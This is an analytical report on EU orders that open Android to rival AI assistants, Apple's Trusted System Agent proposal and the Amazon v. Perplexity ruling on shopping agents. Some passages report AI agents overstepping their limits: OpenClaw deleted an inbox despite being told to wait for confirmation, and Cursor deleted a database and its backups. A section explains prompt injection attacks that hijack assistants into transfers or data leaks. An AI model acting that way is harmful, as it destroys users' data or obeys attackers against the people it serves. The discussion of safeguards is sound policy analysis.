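| 1 August 2028 at the latest | Let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once, in Android 19 |

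A company that applies on the first day should have its answer by the end of May 2027, two months before the last date for opening the functions. After that, Google has to give rivals any new capability within the eleven functions at the same time as its own services get it. The Commission will monitor progress for two years, and Google will report to it regularly.

The extra year for simultaneous wake phrases could matter a lot because, until Google adds them, someone who wants to start ChatGPT by voice may have to give up "Hey Google". Scott Morton valued simultaneous listening because it would let people use several assistants and weaken Google's control over a single default.

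### What changed between April and July

The April draft had thirteen functions. The Commission counts eleven in the decision, and *Keeping the Gate* counts twelve. All three figures depend on two items in the draft, "proactive suggestions" and "integration with first-party services".

The draft described in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* would have let any app contribute and display proactive suggestions. The final text no longer includes these as a separate function, but rival assistants can still make their own suggestions through context-aware intelligence.

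Integration with first-party services meant access to Google's own apps. The Commission now puts this under structured integration, which brings the total to eleven. *Keeping the Gate* treats it as a surviving function renamed "features for access to resources". But that was already the name of a whole group in the April draft, so the Commission's count makes more sense.

The decision also gives Google seven months longer than the draft, which had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of the access to wake phrases and context. Rivals will have to wait another year after the new deadline for simultaneous wake phrases.

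Outsiders will see less of Google's progress under the final order than they would have under the draft. The draft required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones. The final text requires this automatically only for the report on each finished function, and the Commission must request publishable versions of the others. This leaves rivals, who are well placed to notice problems early, with less information.

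The draft told Google to create or open particular programming interfaces, the documented channels through which one program calls another, for functions such as wake phrases. The decision more often describes the result that Google has to achieve. *Keeping the Gate* objects that anyone can test a published interface from outside, whereas checking a result means comparing how Gemini and its rivals behave in practice. But the looser wording would still apply if an interface named in 2026 were obsolete by the time Android 19 arrives, an advantage the commentary gives little weight to.

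### Google as judge of its rivals

Certification is the most contested part of the decision. The five restricted functions let an assistant see across apps and act in them, and *Keeping the Gate* observes that these are worth the most to a competitor. A rival cannot match Gemini at them until it passes a certification test set by Google, which owns Gemini.

The commentary argues that the Commission contradicts itself. In a similar decision about Apple in March 2025, on how other companies' connected devices work with the iPhone, the Commission held that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected trust as a reason for refusing access, because trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. Yet Google can make certification depend on whether a developer keeps up with new threats and has good procedures, which comes close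 to making it depend on whether Google trusts the developer.

*Keeping the Gate* also argues that the conditions are too vague to supervise. The Commission can check whether an interface exists, but "adequately hardened" is a matter of judgement, and Google judges first. The power to suspend raises the same concern because the decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The commentary compares this power with Play Protect, Google's system for disabling harmful apps, which has a record of false alarms.

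According to the commentary, the Commission probably made the change because it considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. That view is reasonable, since a faulty pair of headphones can leak a conversation, but an assistant compromised by prompt injection could spend the user's money. The user's consent offers little protection because users cannot judge beforehand how easily someone could manipulate the assistant.

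There is a good case for testing these assistants, but a weaker one for having Google do it. The four-week limit and the ban on commercial conditions should prevent the most obvious abuses, but they would not stop Google from writing standards that suit the way Gemini works. As the Commission describes them, the conditions apply to third parties, so Gemini does not have to meet them. A slanted standard would be much easier to spot if Google had to put Gemini through the same tests and publish the results.

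### The economic case for the order

Scott Morton argues that because people generally carry one phone, an AI company has to reach them through it. If the company's assistant works badly on that phone, they are more likely to switch assistants than phones, and Google gains users even if Gemini is no better.

She fears that data from those users would strengthen Gemini further, as user data did for Google's search engine. Authorities in Europe and the United States spent over a decade trying to deal with Google's power in search, and she thinks they largely failed. She would rather prevent a monopoly in AI services.

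The comparison with search is imperfect. Scott Morton herself says that AI services arguably face stronger competition now than search engines did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. ChatGPT also became far more popular than Gemini without any special access to phones. But people mostly used it for conversation, which requires little access to the operating system. Its early success is therefore weak evidence of how it would do as an agent, since tasks like ordering groceries require much more access.

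Scott Morton also expects the order to attract AI companies and investors to Europe, where start-ups receive 6% of the world's AI start-up funding, compared with 61% in the United States. This is more speculative, because the order helps OpenAI as much as a new company in Paris, and a start-up does not have to be based in Europe to sell there.

Google keeps one of its advantages under the order, because phone makers can still choose the default assistant and charge for that position. Google can therefore keep paying Samsung to make Gemini the default, and many people will never look for another assistant.

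### Objections from Google and other critics

Google objected on the day the case opened. Its competition counsel, Clare Kelly, called Android "open by design" and said further rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation (Kar-Gupta, Foo and Van Campenhout, 2026, *EU starts proceedings to assist Google in complying with tech rules*, Reuters). She added that competitors' grievances often drove such rules more than consumers' interests did.

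After the decision, Google made a more specific argument in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It says that assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities because phone makers help to vet them, and that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that protection.

Under this arrangement, users who choose a rival assistant can't have the full product unless the rival has a deal with a phone maker, and Google is already paying Samsung to favour Gemini. Phone makers have reason to be careful about what they preload, but certification could vet assistants instead, and Google will write the first draft of its terms. Google's complaint about missing safeguards is therefore hard to accept before those terms exist.

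In *European Commission* (2026), a post on his technology blog Daring Fireball, John Gruber objects to the scale of the order. He thinks the Commission is designing a bad operating system, in which several assistants listen all the time, drain the battery and send personal data to their makers' servers. He worries that a company such as Meta could use data from other apps to target advertisements. He also reads the order as preventing an app like Slack from sharing its data with Gemini alone, so a developer who trusts only one assistant would have to share with all of them.

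Gruber overstates some of his objections. He writes that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to rival assistants, but he overlooks certification and the power to suspend. He also describes background access as unlimited, but the order gives rivals the same access as Google's apps under common rules, so Google can limit rivals' apps if it limits its own. His concern about the microphone and camera is harder to dismiss, since ambient data is not a restricted function and Google cannot require certification for it.

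Gruber mainly predicts that Google will build everything and no major assistant will use it, because the work would benefit their makers only in Europe. He notes that Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU, and nobody has released one. The warning is fair, but most people would notice being able to call ChatGPT from across the room, unlike a new browser engine. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, identifies this ability as one of the changes users could see.

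He also says Google might remove Gemini's deeper features from European phones, though he rates this the least likely outcome and is unsure the order allows it. Delays seem more plausible, because Google has to offer new capabilities to rivals and to Gemini at the same time, and it could postpone the extra work by launching them outside Europe first.

ITIF (2026), a think tank in Washington, told the Commission that the draft would weaken incentives to innovate across Android and would regulate Google like a public utility. Apple, whose own operating systems fall under Article 6(7), also filed a submission alleging legal errors in the draft. The incentive problem is real, because Google will be less keen to build a feature that it has to share free of charge from the first day. But companies that cannot access the microphone chip or the virtual window have little reason to invest in agents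 for Android phones.

### The challenge in court

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against the Android order and a separate order on sharing search data. It filed both appeals at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* (2026).

Google's most serious warning, of "irreversible harm", concerns people's search histories. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the Android order would "weaken vital security protections" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, 2026). The company also repeated its argument that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Users can already install other companies' apps, but the order concerns what those apps can do once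 installed.

An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so unless the court grants a suspension, Google must still publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. Those terms will be the first solid evidence of how Google intends to treat its rivals.

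## Siri AI on the iPhone and Apple's security argument

Apple has the same duty as Google under Article 6(7), but it has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones in the EU instead of opening those phones to rivals. Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026. It can find personal information on a device and carry out multi-step tasks. Apple says that if it launched Siri AI on EU iPhones, the law would force it to give ChatGPT, Claude and every other assistant the same powers, and that this would be dangerous.

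### From the announcement to December

On 13 May, Apple (2026) had responded to the Commission's draft order for Android with a 38-page document. Apple proposed a different design, warned against applying the draft's measures to the iPhone, and said it was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS".

Less than four weeks later, on 8 June, Apple presented Siri AI at its developers' conference and announced that EU users would not get it with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) also rules out the Apple Watch, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Macs and the Vision Pro headset were to get it as planned. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the gatekeeper duties do not extend to macOS or visionOS.

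Apple said it had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would give other assistants safe access to what Siri AI can do. It had also offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and all of the company's other proposals.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared granting one to a police officer letting a driver ignore the speed limit (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)). According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, he also said Apple had failed to develop a form of access that met the EU's privacy and security standards. Apple wrote that it had made proposals over several months,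 while Regnier confirmed "a few contacts" in remarks transcribed in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

Both accounts of the 18 months probably refer to the same offer, in which Apple would have released Siri AI first and given rivals full access up to 18 months later. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* argues that this might have entrenched Apple in a new market. That fear is reasonable because people who have used one assistant for 18 months may not bother to try another. Some delay is normal, though, and the Android order itself gives Google a year to open most functions while Gemini stays available.

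The tone improved over the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). The Commission called it a "constructive exchange" and said work was continuing (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*).

The call did not lead to a launch. iOS 27 reached the public in September. Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (2026) reported the first test version of iOS 27.2 a few days later, on the 16th. By 26 October, Siri AI also worked in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but EU users still did not have it, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026). As of early December, neither side appears to have announced an agreement.

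The stalemate also holds back Apple's rivals. Apple says it has to share Siri AI's capabilities with them only once Siri AI launches. Until then, someone in France who would rather have ChatGPT carry out tasks on her iPhone can't use it that way either.

### One request through the Trusted System Agent

iOS keeps each app in a sandbox, a sealed compartment from which it cannot see or control other apps. An assistant that runs errands has to reach across those compartments. Under the Android draft, rivals would have done so directly, with the user's permission. Under Apple's plan, they would ask an AI agent inside iOS to do it for them.

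Suppose a woman in Lyon has a train ticket in her email and tells ChatGPT, "Let my sister know when my train gets in." Apple has described its agent only in outline, but the request would go roughly as follows.

| Step | What ChatGPT asks for | What Apple's agent does | How it could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the train | The arrival time of today's train | Searches her email and returns "19:42" | Treat her email as off limits, or the search as too broad |
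| Find the sister | A way to reach her | Looks up the contact without revealing the number | Decline to identify her |
| Send the message | "My train gets in at 19:42" | Checks the message, may ask the user to confirm, and sends it | Block the message |

ChatGPT receives only the arrival time from her email, whereas with direct access it might search the whole mailbox to find one ticket. Much less can therefore leak if the assistant makes a mistake or is compromised. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires.

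Apple's agent would see both requests, the text of the message, and the fact that she uses ChatGPT. It would not need to see the rest of her conversation with ChatGPT. Whether Apple itself would learn anything depends on where the agent runs and what it records, which neither the submission nor the June announcement specifies. If the agent ran entirely on her phone and kept no logs, Apple would learn nothing.

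If Apple did collect records, it could learn which errands people give to ChatGPT, how often they do so, and where ChatGPT fails. That information would help Apple decide how to improve Siri AI. Apple could promise not to use the records that way, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it kept the promise.

Mediocre help from Apple's agent may matter more than open refusals. If the agent overlooks the ticket, ChatGPT has to tell the woman that it can't find her train, and she will probably blame ChatGPT. Apple says developers could compete on the quality of their AI because the design would give them equivalent ways to be called up and to appear on the screen. But for any task that involves the rest of the phone, a rival could do no better than Apple's agent allowed.

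Apple promises rivals "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI", but Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that the proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. Both can be true only if Siri AI works under the same limits, and Apple has not said it would.

### Chatbots inside Siri

Apple's Extensions framework lets other companies' chatbots work inside Siri, as ChatGPT already does. If the woman asks Siri what to see in Lyon, Siri can send the question to a chatbot and show her the reply.

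To message her sister, an assistant has to use other apps. On Apple's devices, the main structured way to do this is App Intents, which developers use to offer their apps' actions to Siri and other parts of the system. Answering a question through Siri does not give a chatbot the right to call those actions.

Routing questions is much safer, because a manipulated chatbot could give her a bad answer but could not send messages or buy anything. It also makes the chatbot a weaker competitor, because she still speaks to Siri, and Siri selects which questions to pass on. Extensions would therefore not satisfy a duty to give rivals the same functions as Siri AI.

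Apple's list of the features it withheld from EU iPhones does not name Extensions, but it ends with "other Siri AI capabilities", so it is unclear whether Apple withheld Extensions too.

### Prompt injection

Apple's strongest argument concerns prompt injection, in which an assistant obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. If the assistant is confined to a sandbox, so is most of the damage. Apple argues that if the assistant could act in every app, the same hidden text could lead to a bank transfer or changed security settings, and the phone could not easily tell these from actions the user wanted.

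The research supports the concern. Apple cites a study by Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They tested 13 leading models in a public competition and reported in March 2026 that instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents and code could manipulate all of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly fix the problem.

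But the risk affects both built-in and user-chosen assistants. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with Windows, that could extract a user's personal data after a single click. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had reported that text on a web page could hijack Perplexity's Comet and expose information from the user's accounts. Siri AI runs on models based on Google's Gemini, and Apple's submission contains no evidence that these models resist such attacks better than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

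Apple reprints a chart from Dziemian and colleagues that shows how often attacks succeeded against each model. If models differ in how well they resist attacks, it makes sense to test each assistant before giving it access to other apps. That would include Siri AI, because Apple's ownership of the operating system does not make Siri AI harder to fool.

The Trusted System Agent would reduce the danger without removing it. If an email in the woman's inbox contained hidden instructions, Apple's agent might read it, even though ChatGPT never would. Apple describes the agent as "AI-native" and expects it to understand requests in natural language, so it would probably be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Apple could harden one agent more easily than check dozens of outside assistants, but a weakness in that agent could affect every assistant that relied on it.

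Some of Apple's examples involve no attacker. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. In April the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. These cases support a different kind of protection, in which the system itself holds back a deletion until the user confirms it. This would have protected the director's inbox even after OpenClaw lost track of her instructions, regardless of who made the agent.

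### The limits of consent screens

Apple argues that users cannot protect themselves by deciding which assistants to trust, and good evidence supports this. Yuhao Wu and colleagues studied how 205 people gave permissions to AI agents. Nobody chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent wrongly declared that it needed some data, 78.2% of users believed the claim and agreed to share it.

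Apple also cites Viktorija Paneva and colleagues, who showed 120 people permission requests from augmented-reality apps. Participants confused camera access with access to their stored photos. If people struggle with that distinction, they are unlikely to foresee what an assistant might do with combined access to their email, screen and microphone.

Consent is also weak because one person's decision can expose others. The woman in Lyon may let an assistant read her messages, but her sister, who wrote half of them, hasn't agreed. An attacker who took over the assistant could also use it to deceive her contacts. Apple says relying on individual consent here would be like letting drivers decide whether their cars should have brakes.

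However, Apple exaggerates the Android draft's reliance on consent. It says consent was the draft's only safeguard, but it also quotes provisions that allowed neutral third parties to vet developers. Apple considers those provisions unworkable, which is different from saying the draft had none. The final Android order, adopted two months later, went further and let Google require certification for the most sensitive functions.

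The Trusted System Agent would not do away with consent either, because Apple says it would ask for confirmation "where appropriate". There is a good argument for asking just before an action, since anyone can answer "Send 'My train gets in at 19:42' to your sister?", whereas few people can judge what might follow from "Allow ChatGPT to read your email?" Wu and colleagues tested requests for access to data, which are closer to the second question. Their results are a reason to ask narrow questions at the moment of action, and iOS could do that for any assistant, with or without an AI intermediary.

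More questions would have drawbacks, since people approve frequent prompts without reading them, and prompts can also put users off a rival. Under the draft, Google was not to add friction through unnecessary repeated requests, while Apple wants to remind users regularly of what they have allowed. A fair rule would presumably require the built-in assistant to interrupt users just as often.

The Mac complicates Apple's security argument. A Mac app can record the screen and control other apps if the user grants permission in the settings, and people can install software from outside Apple's store. Apple still launched Siri AI on this more open system in the EU, without the Trusted System Agent.

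This is consistent with Apple's stated reason for the delay, which is that launching Siri AI on an iPhone would bring a legal duty that doesn't apply on a Mac. Apple has never said that Siri AI itself is too dangerous for Europeans. But the argument that a user's consent cannot justify giving an outside assistant such broad access is hard to reconcile with the Mac, where Apple accepts roughly that arrangement.

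Apple could reply that phones need stricter rules. An iPhone goes everywhere with its owner, and many people choose one because they don't want to think about security. The OpenClaw accident also happened on a Mac, so the Mac's openness carries risks. These are good reasons to be more careful on the iPhone, but they don't show that only Apple's design would be careful enough.

### Who has the incentive to protect users

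Apple claims that the owner of an operating system has an incentive to look after its users that app developers do not share. Users trust the owner to keep the device safe, and regulators hold it responsible if it fails. Developers may earn more from users' attention or data.

There is some truth in this. Apple sells expensive phones partly on their reputation for privacy, so a serious breach could badly hurt its business, while a little-known developer could collect data for a few months and disappear. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have reputations to lose and have to comply with EU data protection law, so an argument for excluding unknown developers doesn't automatically apply to them.

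Apple's own examples also show that an incentive to protect users doesn't guarantee security. Besides the attack on Copilot, Apple describes research by the security firm Palo Alto Networks into Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI systems. Excessive default permissions there could let attackers use a compromised model to attack the project it was running in. Microsoft and Google both own major operating systems and have an incentive to protect their users, but their products still had these weaknesses.

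Apple also cites Rishabh Khandelwal and colleagues, who found inconsistencies in the privacy labels of 60% of about 100,000 apps listed on Google Play and the App Store. Developers fill in those labels, so the finding is a fair reason to distrust their own declarations. But Apple and Google run the stores that displayed the labels, and their oversight didn't make the labels reliable.

The larger problem is that Apple competes with the assistants it wants to supervise. A strict rule can keep out a dangerous assistant or a better one, and Apple gains either way. In its submission, Apple openly complains of "free-riding", objects to sharing expensive technology without payment, and warns that compulsory access will discourage investment in the EU. Those objections may be reasonable, but they show that Apple would be protecting its own investments as well as its users.

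### Mediation without Apple as the judge

The evidence on prompt injection and consent justifies putting a safeguard between an assistant and the rest of the phone. An assistant hijacked by hidden text cannot be relied on to stop itself, and OpenAI cannot control what happens in other companies' iPhone apps. Only code inside iOS, which only Apple can add, can stop a message before it leaves the phone.

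This does not mean Apple should write the rules or decide which assistants satisfy them. Apple itself makes a comparison with cars, and carmakers build brakes to standards that public authorities set. Apple could similarly build checks that enforce published rules, while independent testers decide which assistants qualify and an outside body hears appeals.

Apple has two objections to independent vetting. The first is that if a tester approved an app that then harmed people, it would be unclear whether to blame the tester, the developer or Apple. This is a real problem, although the rules could assign responsibility in advance. The second is that an unknown developer should not be treated like the company that maintains the whole system. This is persuasive for the parts of iOS that keep the phone running, but less so for Siri AI, which competes with the products under review. Apple complains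 that independent vetting would remove it as the reviewer, but it has a conflict of interest in that role.

Apple urges the Commission to consult the EU's cybersecurity agency and its data protection board, and complains that the Android draft shows no sign of their involvement. If they were not involved, that was a serious omission. They could also help write the tests for assistants, which would address part of Apple's concern about expertise without making Apple the judge.

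Much of the protection in Apple's plan doesn't require an AI agent. Ordinary software could let ChatGPT search only for travel bookings, end the permission when the task was finished, and ask the woman before sending her message. Unlike fixed rules, the agent can interpret requests. It might detect, for example, that an assistant asked to find a train time had started reading medical emails. But every rival would then depend on how well Apple's AI interpreted its requests. Apple presents the interpretation as a way to save developers work, and for many it would be, so offering it as an option would be much easier to defend than requiring it.

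The law's exception for strictly necessary and proportionate safeguards could cover a mediator, but Apple would have to show that narrower restrictions would not work. Apple accepts that there "may be more than one way to strike that balance". Apple could test whether the Trusted System Agent's limits are compatible with a good assistant by sending Siri AI's own requests through the agent. If Siri AI then worked poorly, rivals would have good reason to refuse the same terms.

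The European Commission says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply. But in its public answer the Commission mainly discusses the 18 months and does not assess the agent technically, so it is unclear whether it objects to any Apple intermediary or mainly to Siri AI's head start. Apple could remove the second objection by launching Siri AI and giving rivals access on the same day.

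## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. It wants to keep the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's browser Comet, off its website. Apple or Google can keep an assistant out of other companies' apps on a phone, but anyone can install a browser with a built-in agent on a laptop, so website owners have to decide which agents to let in.

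In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Amazon would probably lose that claim. The court reasoned that when someone shops with Comet, that person, not Perplexity, is using Amazon's computers. No federal appeals court had applied the Act to AI agents before, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

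### How Comet buys a kettle

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that took Perplexity's side in the appeal, divides Comet into three parts in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). An ordinary browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI systems that work out what the Assistant should do next run on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

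Suppose a man wants a kettle for under $40. He signs in to Amazon through Comet, and Amazon sends back a cookie, a string of characters it will use to recognise him later. The cookie and his password stay on his computer, as they would in Chrome or Firefox. He then opens the Assistant and asks for the kettle.

| Stage | The Assistant, on his computer | Perplexity's servers | What Amazon receives |
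|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Sends his request and a screenshot of the page | Tell the Assistant to search for kettles | A search from his signed-in browser |
| Choice | Sends a screenshot of the results | Pick a kettle and tell the Assistant to open its page | A request for that page |
| Purchase | Sends screenshots of the kettle's page, the basket and the checkout | Tell the Assistant what to click | An order from his account |

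Perplexity told the appeals court that it encrypts the screenshots, uses them only to complete the task or fix software errors, and deletes them within 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Assistant sometimes sends a copy of the page's code instead of a picture. Perplexity also said the Assistant never sends more than the user can see in the browser window. EFF's description of what the Assistant sends also includes browsing history that might be relevant to the task. This difference matters for privacy because browsing history can include pages that are no longer in the window, such as one the user visited last week.

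It did not matter much for the lawsuit. The important point was that Amazon's own expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

### Why Amazon sees Chrome

A browser identifies itself to every website by sending a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome, so the order for the kettle looks as if the man had placed it himself in Chrome. Amazon wanted a string that would identify the Assistant, but Perplexity refused to provide one. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that such a string would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. Before Comet came out, Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store.

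The companies had argued about this for a year. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. This could make it hard for customers to return things. Amazon complained, and Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until they had settled on terms.

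Amazon noticed Comet shopping on its site in August 2025. It alleges that Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In September Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued the next day.

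Perplexity's refusal to label Comet honestly is understandable, because Amazon would probably have blocked it. But Perplexity had promised in 2024 to stay off Amazon's site until the companies reached an agreement. If Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity broke that promise and concealed it, which makes it a less sympathetic advocate for user choice.

### What each company stands to gain

Amazon took in $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Much of that business depends on people looking at sponsored products while they search for something else. Shoppers have little reason to look if an agent chooses for them, and nobody yet knows how much advertisers would pay to reach software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Perplexity has drawn attention to Amazon's advertising interests,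 complaining of "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with.

Amazon could also lose the sale, because an agent can check a dozen shops in the time a person needs to check one, and it may find a lower price elsewhere.

Amazon also has its own assistants to protect. Its chatbot Rufus recommended products and managed baskets, but customers had to click an icon to open it. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers by default in the search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Another Amazon agent, Buy for Me, completes purchases on other retailers' sites for people using Amazon's app. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Buy for Me as experimental.

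Amazon says that apps which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. This position is awkward for Amazon because its own Buy for Me feature also buys from other businesses. If the principle is sound, a small shop must be able to recognise Buy for Me and turn it away.

By November 2025 Amazon had also told several of OpenAI's web crawlers to stay out, including the one that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users. "They want to be the front door," the e-commerce consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025). Amazon has not ruled out deals. PYMNTS noted that the company had advertised for a manager with experience in "agentic commerce" and signalled that it might work with outside agents, presumably on agreed terms.

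Perplexity earns its money from subscriptions, and its Comet browser is easier to sell if it can shop at Amazon. The company told the court that a ban would threaten its multimillion-dollar investment in Comet, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

Shopping data could be valuable to Perplexity too. Kaba points out that its terms of use and privacy notice give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Perplexity says login details stay on the user's computer and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Both can be true, because Perplexity may not be using all the rights its terms give it. It might start using them if it came under pressure to earn more. For the man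 buying a kettle, Amazon has the more obvious conflict of interest, but he could rely more on Perplexity's promise to delete his screenshots if its terms contained the same limit.

### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The court also weighs the public interest and the harm the order would cause the other side.

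On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the request. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the protected parts of Amazon's store, to stop using or creating Amazon accounts for them, and to destroy the data they had obtained. She gave Perplexity seven days to seek help from the Ninth Circuit.

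The appeals court suspended the order just before it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding a ban under a law passed decades before AI agents existed (Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026)). On 4 August the panel threw out the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

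Amazon asked for a rehearing two weeks later. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed Ninth Circuit precedent. It also warned of "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems on terms the owners could not set, according to MLex (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

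### Who accesses Amazon's computers

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out what a company suing under the CFAA must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The loss must total at least $5,000 within a year.

Chesney concentrated on authorisation, where Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's updates from several social networks onto one page. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send messages promoting itself. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that this broke the Act, because users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn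 its own. The court also held that "technological gamesmanship" did not excuse the violation.

Perplexity's conduct looks much like the conduct in *Power Ventures*. Customers gave it access to their accounts, Amazon told it to stop, and it got around Amazon's block. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, it would have had a very hard time avoiding that precedent.

The Ninth Circuit first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's system at all. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not define "access", but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court gave it the technical meaning of entering a computer system or a part of one, such as its files. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which the Ninth Circuit took to mean a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth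 Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). So under the Act, the Assistant cannot be the one who enters Amazon's system.

Of the two remaining candidates, the man and Perplexity, the court chose the man because he gives the Assistant its task and everything Amazon receives comes from his computer. Perplexity's servers only exchange messages with that computer. By contrast, Power Ventures used its own systems to trigger messages on Facebook's platform without first going through a user's computer.

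The court also had reason to read the Act narrowly because the same words apply in criminal cases, where courts follow the rule of lenity and resolve doubts about the law in favour of the accused. The judges were concerned that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. EFF had warned that a broad reading might also let websites outlaw password managers and screen readers. It noted that in 2020 Facebook used anti-hacking laws to threaten the makers of a browser that changed how Facebook looked.

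Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason. That part of the ruling is less convincing, because California defines access to include causing input to a computer, and Perplexity's servers choose what the Assistant types and clicks. The panel replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and it again thought that person was the user.

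Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who is using it, because Perplexity's servers guide it through every page. The route of the messages doesn't quite settle it either. A criminal who takes over someone's laptop and uses it to break into a bank's computers also sends the bank nothing directly, but no court would treat the laptop's owner as the one who broke in. Comet differs because its user asked it for something, such as a kettle. The court's reasoning is strongest when the agent does roughly what its user wanted, and it weakens as the agent or its maker makes decisions the user didn't ask for.

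### Agents that work differently

The court limited its ruling to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon "on the record before us". It said the answer might change if an AI company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers communicated directly with the website.

| Change to the facts | What contacts Amazon | Likely effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model runs entirely on the man's laptop | His laptop | Stronger, because the maker sends no instructions |
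| The agent and its browser run in the maker's data centre | The maker's computers | Much weaker, because this resembles *Power Ventures* |
| The maker orders through its own Amazon account, as with Buy with Pro | The maker's account | Weakest, because Amazon's customer is the maker |
| The agent restocks the man's kitchen for months without asking him | His laptop | Uncertain, because the agent has more autonomy |
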